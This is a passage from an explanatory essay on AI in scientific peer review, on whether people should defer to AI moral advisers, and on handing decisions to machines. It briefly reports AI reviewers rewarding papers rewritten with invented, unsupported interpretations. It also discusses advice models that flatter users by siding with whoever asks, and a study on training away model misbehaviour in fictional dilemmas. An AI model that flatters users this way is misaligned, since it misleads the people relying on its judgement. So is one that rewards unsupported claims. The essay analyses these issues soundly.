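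AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The result held across different instructions, both rewriting models and all three reviewing models. Most of the changes were stylistic, with more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Where the model changed the substance, it mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support.

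Inventing an interpretation makes a paper worse, so an AI reviewer that rewards it has failed at its job, even if clearer papers deserve higher scores. The gain in score is modest, though, and the researchers tested the rewritten papers only on AI reviewers. Confident prose easily impresses people too, so without a human comparison nobody can say how much more it sways AI reviewers.

Their better argument is that if every conference used similar models, a trick that worked on one would work everywhere, and authors would have good reason to use it on every paper. An author who learns how to please one human reviewer gains little, because the next paper will go to somebody else. The rewritten papers also resembled one another more than the originals did, so the reviewing system might influence how scientists write.

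### The machine's mistakes and the users' mistakes

Better machines would fix some of these failures, more careful users would fix others, and neither would fix the rest. Statistical significance is the clearest case of misuse. The computer calculates the p-value correctly, but a researcher may mistake it for the probability that she is wrong, and a better computer would not prevent that mistake.

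Claude's complaint about the air pollution paper was mistaken, and a model that kept better track of long documents would not have made it. A careful editor could have caught the mistake by looking for the correction in the paper. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, although progress has been uneven. Several models released in early 2026 did no better than their predecessors on a test that Kim and colleagues built from their data. Editors who don't know a field will find it harder to catch mistakes a model makes because it doesn't know what the field expects.

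AI reviews overlap partly because of the models, but the overlap does little harm until somebody counts three AI reviews as three independent opinions. The harm from laundering also depends on how the reviews are used. AI reviewers do praise papers too readily, but authors gain little from this if the AI gives no score, as at AAAI-26.

Even an excellent AI review misleads the editor about how many people have read the paper if a reviewer passes it off as their own. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. At ICML 2026, reviewers could agree to work without language models, and the organisers used marked PDF files to catch those who broke that agreement. They flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

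Reviewers can use AI without giving up their own judgement. At ICLR 2025, an AI tool sent reviewers suggestions after they had written their reviews, and they revised about a quarter of the reviews. The order may have mattered, because people who have already formed a view are probably less prone to automation bias than people who see the machine's answer first. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) found that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. In 2026, NeurIPS is running an experiment that compares ways of using a language model while reviewing. The senior reviewers who grade the results do not know who had help.

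If AI does narrow the range of scientific questions, the cause may be many scientists making reasonable choices, rather than faulty models or careless users. A young biologist who chooses a topic with plenty of data, uses AI well and publishes three times as many papers has made a sensible decision, but when thousands of biologists do the same, fewer people study other topics. Better models might reduce the problem by making those topics easier to study, but telling individual scientists to think harder would not. Funders and employers could do the most, because they can reward work on neglected questions.

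A journal editor whose two referees disagree can learn a good deal from an AI review. If the review contains the objection that the experiment cannot rule out a rival explanation, the editor can check this by rereading the experiment. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, similarly distinguishes improving a paper, which AI reviews can do, from deciding whether to publish it. But an editor who uses the AI's recommendation to break the tie without checking the objection has replaced one ritual with another. Agreement from two more models would not help much.

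## Should anyone defer to a machine on moral questions?

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because a trusted source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Many people would find it odd if somebody gave up meat only because a friend had said that eating it was wrong, even if the friend was usually right about such things, although most people who pick wild mushrooms would let an expert tell them which ones are poisonous without needing to know why. Philosophers have mostly debated deference to human advisers, but language models now give moral advice to anyone who asks. Someone who defers to a model about eating meat accepts its answer without checking it, whereas a journal editor can check an AI reviewer's objection by rereading the experiment.

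### What deference leaves out

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that if there were no moral truths to learn, people should give up moral judgements altogether, not just stop taking other people's word about them. But people still make moral judgements, and think it important to make their own. Moral experts are hard to find and often disagree, but this is not enough reason to refuse to defer to them, because it gives people just as much reason to doubt themselves.

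Alison Hills argued in 2009 that deference can give someone a correct moral belief but not moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on farms. A woman who understands this can follow somebody else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. If she learns how the animals live, she can conclude that eating them is wrong, and if she hears only that it is wrong, she can work out why. She can also do both for a similar case that nobody has discussed with her, such as leather shoes. Someone who has only taken a friend's word about meat will have to ask the friend again about the shoes.

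Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim, which people seldom learn just by being told. She also thinks an action deserves full moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of self-interest. Hills adds one who gives it only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper means well, but isn't responding to what makes it right.

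Robert Howell worries more about character. His paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* takes its title from an imaginary app that answers moral questions. Someone who learned from such an app that they should give to the needy might have no desire to give, and the belief might be unconnected to anything else they thought. Hills answers that people's own intuitions can be just as isolated, and that a true belief is at least a start.

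None of this shows that people should refuse to defer. Howell allows that they should perhaps defer almost every time, if they would otherwise risk doing something wrong. Hills compares people with poor moral judgement to people who can't stop after one glass of wine. A temperate person stops at one glass, but that doesn't mean everyone should try to. Some people can improve by practising their own judgement, but others would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

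*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, ignoring what others tell them may not help people understand more. A student who looks up the answer to a maths problem can still work out the proof, and knowing the answer usually helps, though many students stop once they have the answer.

### Four times as likely to do wrong

The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and is sometimes morally required. He thinks people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal.

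Suppose a doctor faces 100 hard yes-or-no moral decisions, each about a different patient. She would get 80 right by herself, and an adviser would get 95 right. If she acts on her own view because she wants to make up her own mind, she wrongs 20 patients instead of 5.

She might hope to avoid this by thinking every case through and following the adviser only when she is persuaded. If her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, the figures are as follows:

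| | Cases | Doctor right | Adviser right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| They disagree | 23 | 4 | 19 |

If she overrules the adviser whenever they disagree, she is back to 80 correct decisions. To get more than 95 right, she would have to overrule it more often in the 4 cases where she is right than in the 19 where it is right. But when the two agree, they are wrong in only 1 of 77 cases, so she could spend most of her time on the 23 where they disagree.

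The sum treats every mistake as equally bad. If each of the adviser's mistakes is ten times as bad as each of the doctor's, her 20 mistakes do 20 units of harm and the adviser's 5 do 50. This is no objection to Enoch's principle, which applies only when all else is equal. But the severity of mistakes matters for machines, which may make mistakes that no sane person would make. A doctor who always defers may also never improve on being right 80 per cent of the time, and the adviser may not always be available.

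Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, and he traces it to the emotions. A man who knows how pigs live can be horrified by it, but if he knows only that eating them is wrong for some reason, he has nothing in particular to be horrified by. Enoch finds the same unease about any evidence that an act is wrong which doesn't show why. This seems to capture what is missing from moral deference, and it fits well with what Hills says about understanding. But it would be strange to tell the fifteen patients that the doctor had wronged them because she wanted to have the right feelings.

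### A wedding, a suit and a steak

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral deference is a special problem. Sliwa points out that people constantly rely on moral advice. A couple planning a wedding, for example, wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They ask a friend because they would gain from a yes and don't trust their own judgement. If they kept thinking about it after the friend said no, they might persuade themselves that it was fair.

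People also defer because someone else is better at noticing a particular kind of wrong. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at spotting unfairness.

Hills would call the wedding case advice, which people assess for themselves, and keep "testimony" for what they simply believe. Sliwa thinks this distinction fails because people who take advice sometimes hardly assess it, such as when they don't trust their own judgement, and people who accept testimony often do. A patient should not take a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, for instance, even if a trusted doctor recommended it.

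She argues that these cases seem odd for reasons other than the deference itself. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is shocking that he has to ask, but since he doesn't know, he is right to phone. Susan asks her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother afterwards, which would be just as bad if she were asking about money. Eleanor gives up meat on a friend's word, but thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about eating meat, and another equally sensible friend might have persuaded her of the opposite. Someone whose painting may be a Monet is in the same position when the experts are divided.

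Sliwa's point about Eleanor makes deferring to a machine harder to justify. Few people need a language model to tell them to save a drowning child, and many of the questions they do find hard are controversial. Mitsuyama and colleagues found that language models also disagree about some medical dilemmas, and by Sliwa's standard a doctor shouldn't simply believe any one of them about those cases. Her defence works much better for the wedding, where most outsiders would agree and the couple mainly need someone who doesn't stand to gain.

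*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know the answer. If so, the suspicion should fade when the adviser is clearly better placed than the person asking, but someone would first have to show that this is true of a machine.

### How could anyone know?

Sarah McGrath, whose argument Sliwa discusses, thinks it is very hard to find out who has unusually good moral judgement. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but moral answers can't be checked against outcomes in this way. To score people's moral answers, a tester has to use their own moral reasoning to work out which answers are right.

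Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgement either, so the lack of an independent check is no reason to prefer it to a friend's. People believe what others say they saw, even though nobody can test another person's eyesight without using their own eyes or somebody else's. She thinks it is enough to have good reason to trust the friend on the question at hand, for example because the friend has judged well before or given sensible answers to related questions.

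This answer is convincing for friends. A friend who has judged ten family quarrels well will probably judge the eleventh well, because people who share a way of life tend to go wrong in familiar ways. A similar record is a less reliable guide to a model's next judgement. Gemini's answer about the girl with the broken elbow changed when the researchers reworded the question, whereas a surgeon who knew the rules on consent would probably have answered both versions the same way.

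Sensible answers to easy questions are also weak evidence that a model will answer hard ones well. Suppose Eleanor asks a model 100 moral questions whose answers she is sure of, and it agrees with her on 98. The score would be the same whether the model was right about nearly all hard questions or only half of them. She could learn more from cases she now thinks she once got wrong. If she described one as she saw it at the time, and the model pointed out what she had missed, she would have some reason to trust it. She would still be relying on her present view, but the model would have corrected a mistake instead of repeating it.

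MedEthEx, an early program, shows how reliability can mean two things. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly it bore on four duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, to do good and to be just. She then said which response was right, and the program worked out a procedure that accounted for all her verdicts. It needed one answer to every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

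Researchers can measure how well such a program predicts its trainer's judgements, but accurate predictions don't show that the trainer is right. Like Goldberg's copies of clinicians, a copy of an ethicist might be more reliable than the original because it would be more consistent, but it would also repeat any mistake she made consistently. *Limitations of Computational Morality* observes that people who want artificial moral experts assume both that moral expertise exists and that a machine can have it.

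### An adviser with the user's own values

Having users supply the values is one way to avoid asking whether a machine is right about morality. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from the fact that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the rubbish in the nearest bin will go, and a shopper who cares about hens can't investigate every farm before choosing eggs. Software could gather the facts and recommend which bin to use or which eggs to buy. All its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

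Giubilini and Savulescu model their proposed software on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and has no personal interests or passions that could distort its verdict. The software would also handle facts impartially, but each user would supply the values. Users who could not state their values would answer questions about particular situations, and the software would infer rules from the answers. Others could choose a version prepared by experts, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.

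This works for eggs, where the user has one clear aim and lacks information. It gets harder when her values conflict. If the eggs from the best-kept hens come from a farm that underpays its workers, "if these are your principles" doesn't settle which box to buy, because she has never decided how much each principle counts. The software could ask her, but then she is doing the judging. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values change, and that they often don't recognise all their values.

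Some users will also have terrible values. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of experts install moral filters, so that the adviser never recommends killing or stealing, for example. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. But a doctor might think that patients' wishes hardly matter. The adviser could give him an excellent estimate of the survival chances of the man with chest pain, and then recommend treating him by force. The panel would have to decide whether to filter out that recommendation, so the design still leaves the panel to judge who is right about morality.

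Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice would make people think. A user who asked for utilitarian advice might be told to give away half her income, and then decide to give a third or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubts that this would happen often. The user can enter her values without reflecting on them, then accept or reject a verdict without understanding how it relates to those values. If she stopped using the adviser, she would make the same choices as before. Lara notes that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had said an earlier version of the adviser might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

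### An adviser that asks questions

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an assistant that would question its users, as Socrates did. After the user gives a first answer to a moral problem, the assistant asks what evidence she has, what she means by her main terms and whether her conclusion follows. It also tells her what the main ethical theories imply, warns her about things that might be clouding her judgement, such as her physical or mental state, and helps her plan how to carry out her decision. SocrAI, Lara's later version, would also train her to imagine how other people think and feel.

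The machine might ask Eleanor whether she objects to killing animals or only to how farms keep them. If she objected only to how farms keep them, it could ask about a pig that had lived well. She might still disagree with her friend, but she could explain her view and apply it to leather shoes, which is most of what Hills means by understanding.

In 2021 Lara had to imagine building this assistant from IBM's debating program and GPT-3. Now anybody can ask a language model to question them in this way. It is less clear how many people would want that. Lara admits that the people Socrates questioned often became hostile, and that the assistant may suit only those who already agree that an unexamined life isn't worth living.

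Lara wants the assistant to stay neutral about values and enforce only good reasoning. But questions can steer people just as answers can, much as the reworded question about the broken elbow steered Gemini. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that the original design also has the assistant check whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible, which starts to introduce moral content.

A strictly neutral assistant would have a worse problem with the doctor who thinks patients' wishes hardly matter. If he had his facts straight and answered every question consistently, the assistant would have nothing left to object to. Enoch's argument applies here because the patient bears the risk. Questioning suits someone who has time to think and whose mistakes mostly affect herself. If a doctor is about to do something terrible to someone else, an adviser should say so.

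### Rated better than students

An ordinary chatbot will usually give its opinion when asked. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied what people think of such opinions. They analysed the answers of 286 American adults, who compared pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The ten acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, one passage was by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the other was by a philosophy student. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68.

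For each pair, participants chose the passage they agreed with more, the author who seemed more trustworthy and so on, or said they had no preference. They did not know that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. The machine gained a point each time a participant preferred its passage and lost one each time the participant preferred the student's, so its lead could range from −10 to 10.

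| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 |
| Rational | 2.4 |
| Agreed with more | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 |
| Virtuous | 1.2 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |

A lead of 3 could mean that someone preferred the machine six times and the student three times, and had no preference once. GPT-4 therefore passed the *comparative* moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people judge its answers to be at least as moral as a person's. It failed the ordinary version, because when the researchers revealed that one passage in each pair came from a computer, between 58 and 82 per cent of participants correctly identified it, depending on the act. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped people identify them. Wording and length probably helped too, since 70 per cent of participants mentioned each, and GPT-4's passages were about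 a quarter longer.

GPT-4 did well, but the test could not show that it had good moral judgement. Hardly anyone doubts that armed robbery is wrong, so people were comparing two explanations of a verdict they already held. A machine could win every such comparison and still misjudge all the hard cases. The human competitors were also students writing a few sentences for a class. A hospital choosing an adviser would want to know how the machine compared with its ethics committee.

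*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a psychological test that asks people to rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma. Its index, from 0 to 100, measures how much they rate arguments on quality rather than on whether they support their own side. In 2023, ChatGPT averaged 29 with GPT-4 and 19 with the older GPT-3.5, which the researchers called medium competence. Each version's scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points across repeated runs of the same test, so a single run was a poor measure of its competence. Current models may do much better, but even a perfect score would not show that a model's verdicts were right, because a person can appreciate the best arguments on both sides and still choose the wrong one.

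### Advice that pleases

Aharoni and colleagues worry that people will accept harmful guidance because it is well put. They cite research in which a language model's advice influenced people's moral judgements about as much when people knew its source as when they thought it came from a human adviser. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' own study said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, but most had little experience of chatbots.

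Training a model on people's ratings could even make its advice worse, because people like to hear that they are in the right. If one person in a quarrel is right and the other is wrong, and both are equally likely to ask for advice, an adviser that always sides with whoever is asking will be right only half the time. Both might still rate it highly. Such an adviser would serve the couple planning the wedding especially badly, because they asked for advice to set aside their own interests.

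Flattery of this kind is one moral fault that researchers can detect without knowing the right answer. They could give a model the same facts about a couple's quarrel twice, once with the husband asking and once with the wife. If the model's answer each time is that the other spouse is to blame, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

### Learning why

Testers can find faults only in the cases they try, so anyone who defers to a model about a new case is relying on its good behaviour to carry over. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested when good behaviour carries over to new cases.

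In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It almost eliminated the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped.

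These results look a little like Hills's distinction. A model trained on the test cases was like Eleanor after her friend's verdict on meat, while one trained to explain what people should do was better prepared for new situations. The resemblance may be superficial, because the experiments measured whether the models behaved well, not whether their advice was right, and people often give better advice than they follow.

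A person has the best grounds for deferring when the question is ordinary, her own interests bias her judgement, and the model gives the same answer whoever asks. The couple could reasonably defer to it about the wedding. The ethics committee most needs outside help with strange cases, and a model's good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence that it will judge strange ones well. The committee would do better to ask the model for its reasons and check whether they are sound.

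## Are some decisions wrong to hand over even to a reliable machine?

Suppose the ethics committee checked a machine's reasons for years and always found them sound, and the machine made fewer mistakes than the committee, even in strange cases. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum would still have objected to letting it decide. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. Philosophers have since offered other arguments for this conclusion. Each has to be strong enough to justify accepting the extra mistakes that people would make.

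### The program that people confided in

Weizenbaum's worries grew out of ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how the program searched each sentence for keywords and used a rule attached to a keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. Some keywords ranked above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind, and the program might answer "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied therapists who mostly turn their patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

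Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR and talked to it as if it were a person. Although he knew how little there was behind the replies, he wrote in his book that he saw no way to "put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could attain in principle. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reviewed the book and took him to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no such bound and added that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers can't do something.

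Weizenbaum claimed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer cannot learn about the world as a human being does. McCarthy (1976) answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that people who can neither see nor hear also have very different experiences, yet can develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This is a good reply to the idea that different experience must produce an alien mind. But deaf-blind people have human bodies and families, so their experience is much more like other people's than a computer's is.

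In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. His main claim was that people ought not to give computers such tasks, because he thought computers would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the same passage he gave a second reason, that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second reason would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but the first would still apply, because Weizenbaum wrote "always and necessarily".

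### Deciding and choosing

Commentators often sum up Weizenbaum's view as a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding means working out what follows from given rules and goals, which a computer can do. Choosing takes judgement, including about which goals to pursue. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer applying logic alone would not be judging, because its decision would be "nothing more than a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome.

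Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A computer told to give the bed to whoever is more likely to survive can decide who gets it. But somebody first had to choose survival as the criterion, when they could have chosen how long each patient had waited. If this turned out to be a bad way to allocate beds, McCarthy would have blamed the assumption that only survival counts. He objected to criticising logic itself for wrong answers that come from the wrong assumptions people put into a program.

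Counting the possible outcomes is a poor way to tell choosing from deciding. A language model may by chance give different answers to the same question, but that doesn't turn its calculation into a choice. A kind person who sees a child drowning may be unable to walk away, but the rescue is still that person's own act.

The distinction works better if choosing means settling what matters, but it no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did in 1976. If a doctor describes both patients to a language model without mentioning a rule, the model will still recommend one, giving some weight to survival and some to waiting time. Weizenbaum could reply that people should not let a machine settle what matters for them. He didn't want people to leave moral questions to human experts either.

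### If machine therapy cured people

McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum agreed that people should sometimes practise psychotherapy, so he could not object to the task itself. He replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient and the surgeon lose by it.

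Weizenbaum thought many surgeons spend so many years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew that they come to see them as nothing more. Eventually, he thought, they see everyone this way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some distance while operating, but he wanted them to remember that the patient is a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody encourage patients to regard *themselves* as mere objects, and he feared that computer therapy would necessarily encourage this.

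McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. By the same reasoning, a program that left patients thinking of themselves as objects would not have cured them. He had no program to defend, and thought it was too early to work on a computer therapist because people didn't understand the mind well enough. But he challenged Weizenbaum to debate whether trying to build one was immoral if the builders tested its benefits and side effects as medicine customarily does.

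Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought it would be bad for a treatment to teach people to see themselves as objects, and Weizenbaum also doubted that such a treatment could "cure" anyone in the full sense of the word. They disagreed about whether a machine therapist would necessarily have this effect. Weizenbaum's example doesn't show that it would, because it is about how surgery affects surgeons, and patients can have an operation without coming to see themselves as objects. McCarthy's approach seems better here, since researchers could ask patients how they see themselves before and after treatment.

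Weizenbaum also feared that machine therapy would spread an image of human beings that did great damage to the whole culture, which would be much harder to test. A trial with a few hundred patients couldn't detect this. The change might take a generation and would also affect people who never used the program, so there would be nobody to compare the patients with.

McCarthy also asked Weizenbaum to define the "obscenity" he saw in some AI research, so that a graduate student could be sure to avoid it. This was a fair request. If the objection to machine therapy is that it harms patients or their culture, then a machine that did no such harm would be acceptable. Anyone who thinks some decisions should never be handed to a machine needs an objection that would still apply if nobody was worse off.

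### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered such an objection in 2015, when they wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, explains, they held that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions just as good as people's. The argument also applies to hospitals and courts:

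1. Whoever makes a life-or-death decision should make it for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine doesn't take anything to count in favour of an act. It only produces an output.
4. So a machine cannot make a life-or-death decision for the right reasons, even when it makes the right decision.

Two doctors might both leave the man with chest pain alone, one because it is his life, and the other out of contempt for old people and relief at being rid of him. They act the same way, but most people would be appalled if the hospital knowingly hired the second. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think using a machine is objectionable in a similar way, because the machine has no concern for him either.

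An autonomous weapon doesn't despise the person it kills. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to use a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who are only likely to act for the right ones. On this view, the objection that machines cannot kill for the right reasons favours human soldiers only if those soldiers always do.

People do not have to be ideal to do better than a machine, but they do have to behave fairly well. Suppose hospital staff make 1,000 decisions, 900 out of concern for the patient and 100 out of spite or fear of a lawsuit. If each good motive adds *g*, each bad one subtracts *w*, and a machine's lack of motive counts as zero, the staff do better than the machine when 900*g* is more than 100*w*. This requires a bad motive to be less than nine times as bad as a good one is good.

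It is also unclear how much motives matter to the person affected by a decision. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. Most patients would be glad to know that their doctor cared about them, but many would choose a machine that was more likely to be right over a doctor who cared. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser themselves allowed that a machine could make so many fewer mistakes that using it was justified overall, and Simpson thinks their argument fails altogether.

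### What judges and doctors owe people

People who want to keep some decisions human often appeal to dignity. In May 2026 the Vatican published *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), "on safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo XIV signed it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about the condition of industrial workers, which suggests he sees AI as a social question of similar importance. A Catholic might defer to the Pope on what dignity requires, but other people would need an argument they could assess themselves.

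Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives a reason not to hand over some decisions that applies even when the machine reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. Someone facing life in prison, or the loss of cover for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who only reads out a machine's sentence does not bear it. The machine can't bear it either, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share the defendant's vulnerability.

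She also objects that a machine would judge people by statistics about others, such as those who live in the same area, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But Grove and Meehl's example of the operation showed that the success rate among similar patients can be the best guide an individual has. A language model can also read everything in a defendant's file, including details that a tired judge might skip.

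The argument from recognition doesn't depend on the point about statistics, but it has its own difficulties. A judge who hurries through sixty cases in a morning may give none of the defendants much recognition. Susienka could rightly answer that this judge is failing in a duty that a machine could not carry out at all, but the defendants would still not get that recognition.

A hospital might also let the machine decide what to do and have a doctor explain the decision to the patient's wife and listen to her. Susienka would say that the doctor is only reporting an output unless she endorses it as her own judgement about the patient. If the doctor examined the case well enough to do that, she would be consulting the machine rather than delegating the decision to it. But much of what the wife wants may be attention and honesty, which the doctor can give even if she didn't make the decision.

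The hardest case for Susienka is one where recognition and accuracy conflict. Suppose a judge looks an innocent man in the eye, feels how serious the decision is, and wrongly sends him to prison for life, when a machine would have acquitted him. The man would not think the judge had protected his dignity, and respecting him surely includes caring whether he gets the right verdict.

Susienka accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She does not want to stop them from having one. This seems right, but if people can give up a human decision, the argument supports only letting them claim one. Officials can't insist on a human decision for the sake of the dignity of someone who doesn't want it. It is harder to let the defendant choose in a criminal court, because the victim and the public also have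 an interest in who judges the case.

### What people lose when they stop deciding

Susienka argues that handing over decisions also damages the dignity of the people who do it. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Suppose a government used AI to infer from its citizens' data what they wanted, and then acted for them. Even if the AI guessed correctly, the citizens might stop thinking of their society as something they could shape.

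A judge who keeps having to impose a harsh sentence may begin to ask whether the law is a good one. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society every statement about what the law requires is also a question about whether people should follow it. Her examples include Americans who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to help return those who had escaped slavery. A machine could perfectly predict how courts would apply such a law without anyone having to ask whether to obey it.

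This is a benefit of human decisions, but people can get it without making every decision. Judges who decided one case in ten would still see what the law did to defendants. Citizens who make bad decisions about their own society also suffer much of the harm themselves, whereas a doctor who insists on deciding so that her moral judgement doesn't weaken puts her patients at risk.

### Nobody to blame

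In a 1972 article quoted by Berry, Weizenbaum also worried that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Philosophers now discuss this as the *responsibility gap*, which arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) traces the modern debate to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people blame its designer or owner, who controls how it works. Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine learns from experience, because nobody told it to do what it did. People must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the point to autonomous weapons. He argued that a just war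 requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a patient refuses treatment and the machine advises the ward to respect his refusal. He dies, and the staff then learn that an infection had confused him. The nurse followed hospital policy, the managers had tested the machine on thousands of cases, and the engineers had not designed it to ignore signs of infection. It isn't obvious that any of them did wrong.

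"Responsibility" covers several things, and some are easier to supply than others. Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that lists five possible gaps, which would look like this in the hospital:

| Gap | What goes wrong | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Nobody explains the death | Name someone who must explain it |
| Culpability | Nobody deserves the blame | Perhaps nothing |
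| Compensation | Nobody pays the family | Accept liability in advance |
| Obligation | Nobody has a duty to prevent the next death | Give someone that duty |
| Virtue | Nobody tries to become a person who takes responsibility | Encourage it, though no rule can create it |

The hospital can therefore fill most of the gaps before it switches the machine on. The gap in blame is harder to fill, and philosophers disagree about whether it exists. Many argue that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, much as they are for employees they direct or animals they train. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues against Sparrow that people's ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to work out who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. Danaher also discusses Di Nucci, who imagines hospital managers dividing a budget between treatments. Di Nucci sees no reason why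 managers who would be responsible for the result of their own decision should escape responsibility by letting a machine decide.

Daniel Tigard disagrees. He argues that if no person is to blame and the machine is not something one can blame, then nothing is missing, and it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of this debate repeats an older one about how far feelings such as resentment should shape our idea of responsibility.

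Tigard seems right about some deaths. A doctor who takes every reasonable precaution can miss a rare infection too, and then nobody is to blame either. It is more troubling if the machine overlooks something that any competent doctor would have noticed, such as a high fever. The patient's wife would then have good reason to feel that somebody should answer for it. The managers could at least answer for putting the system in charge of the ward, if they knew or should have known that it makes this kind of mistake.

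### When a gap is welcome

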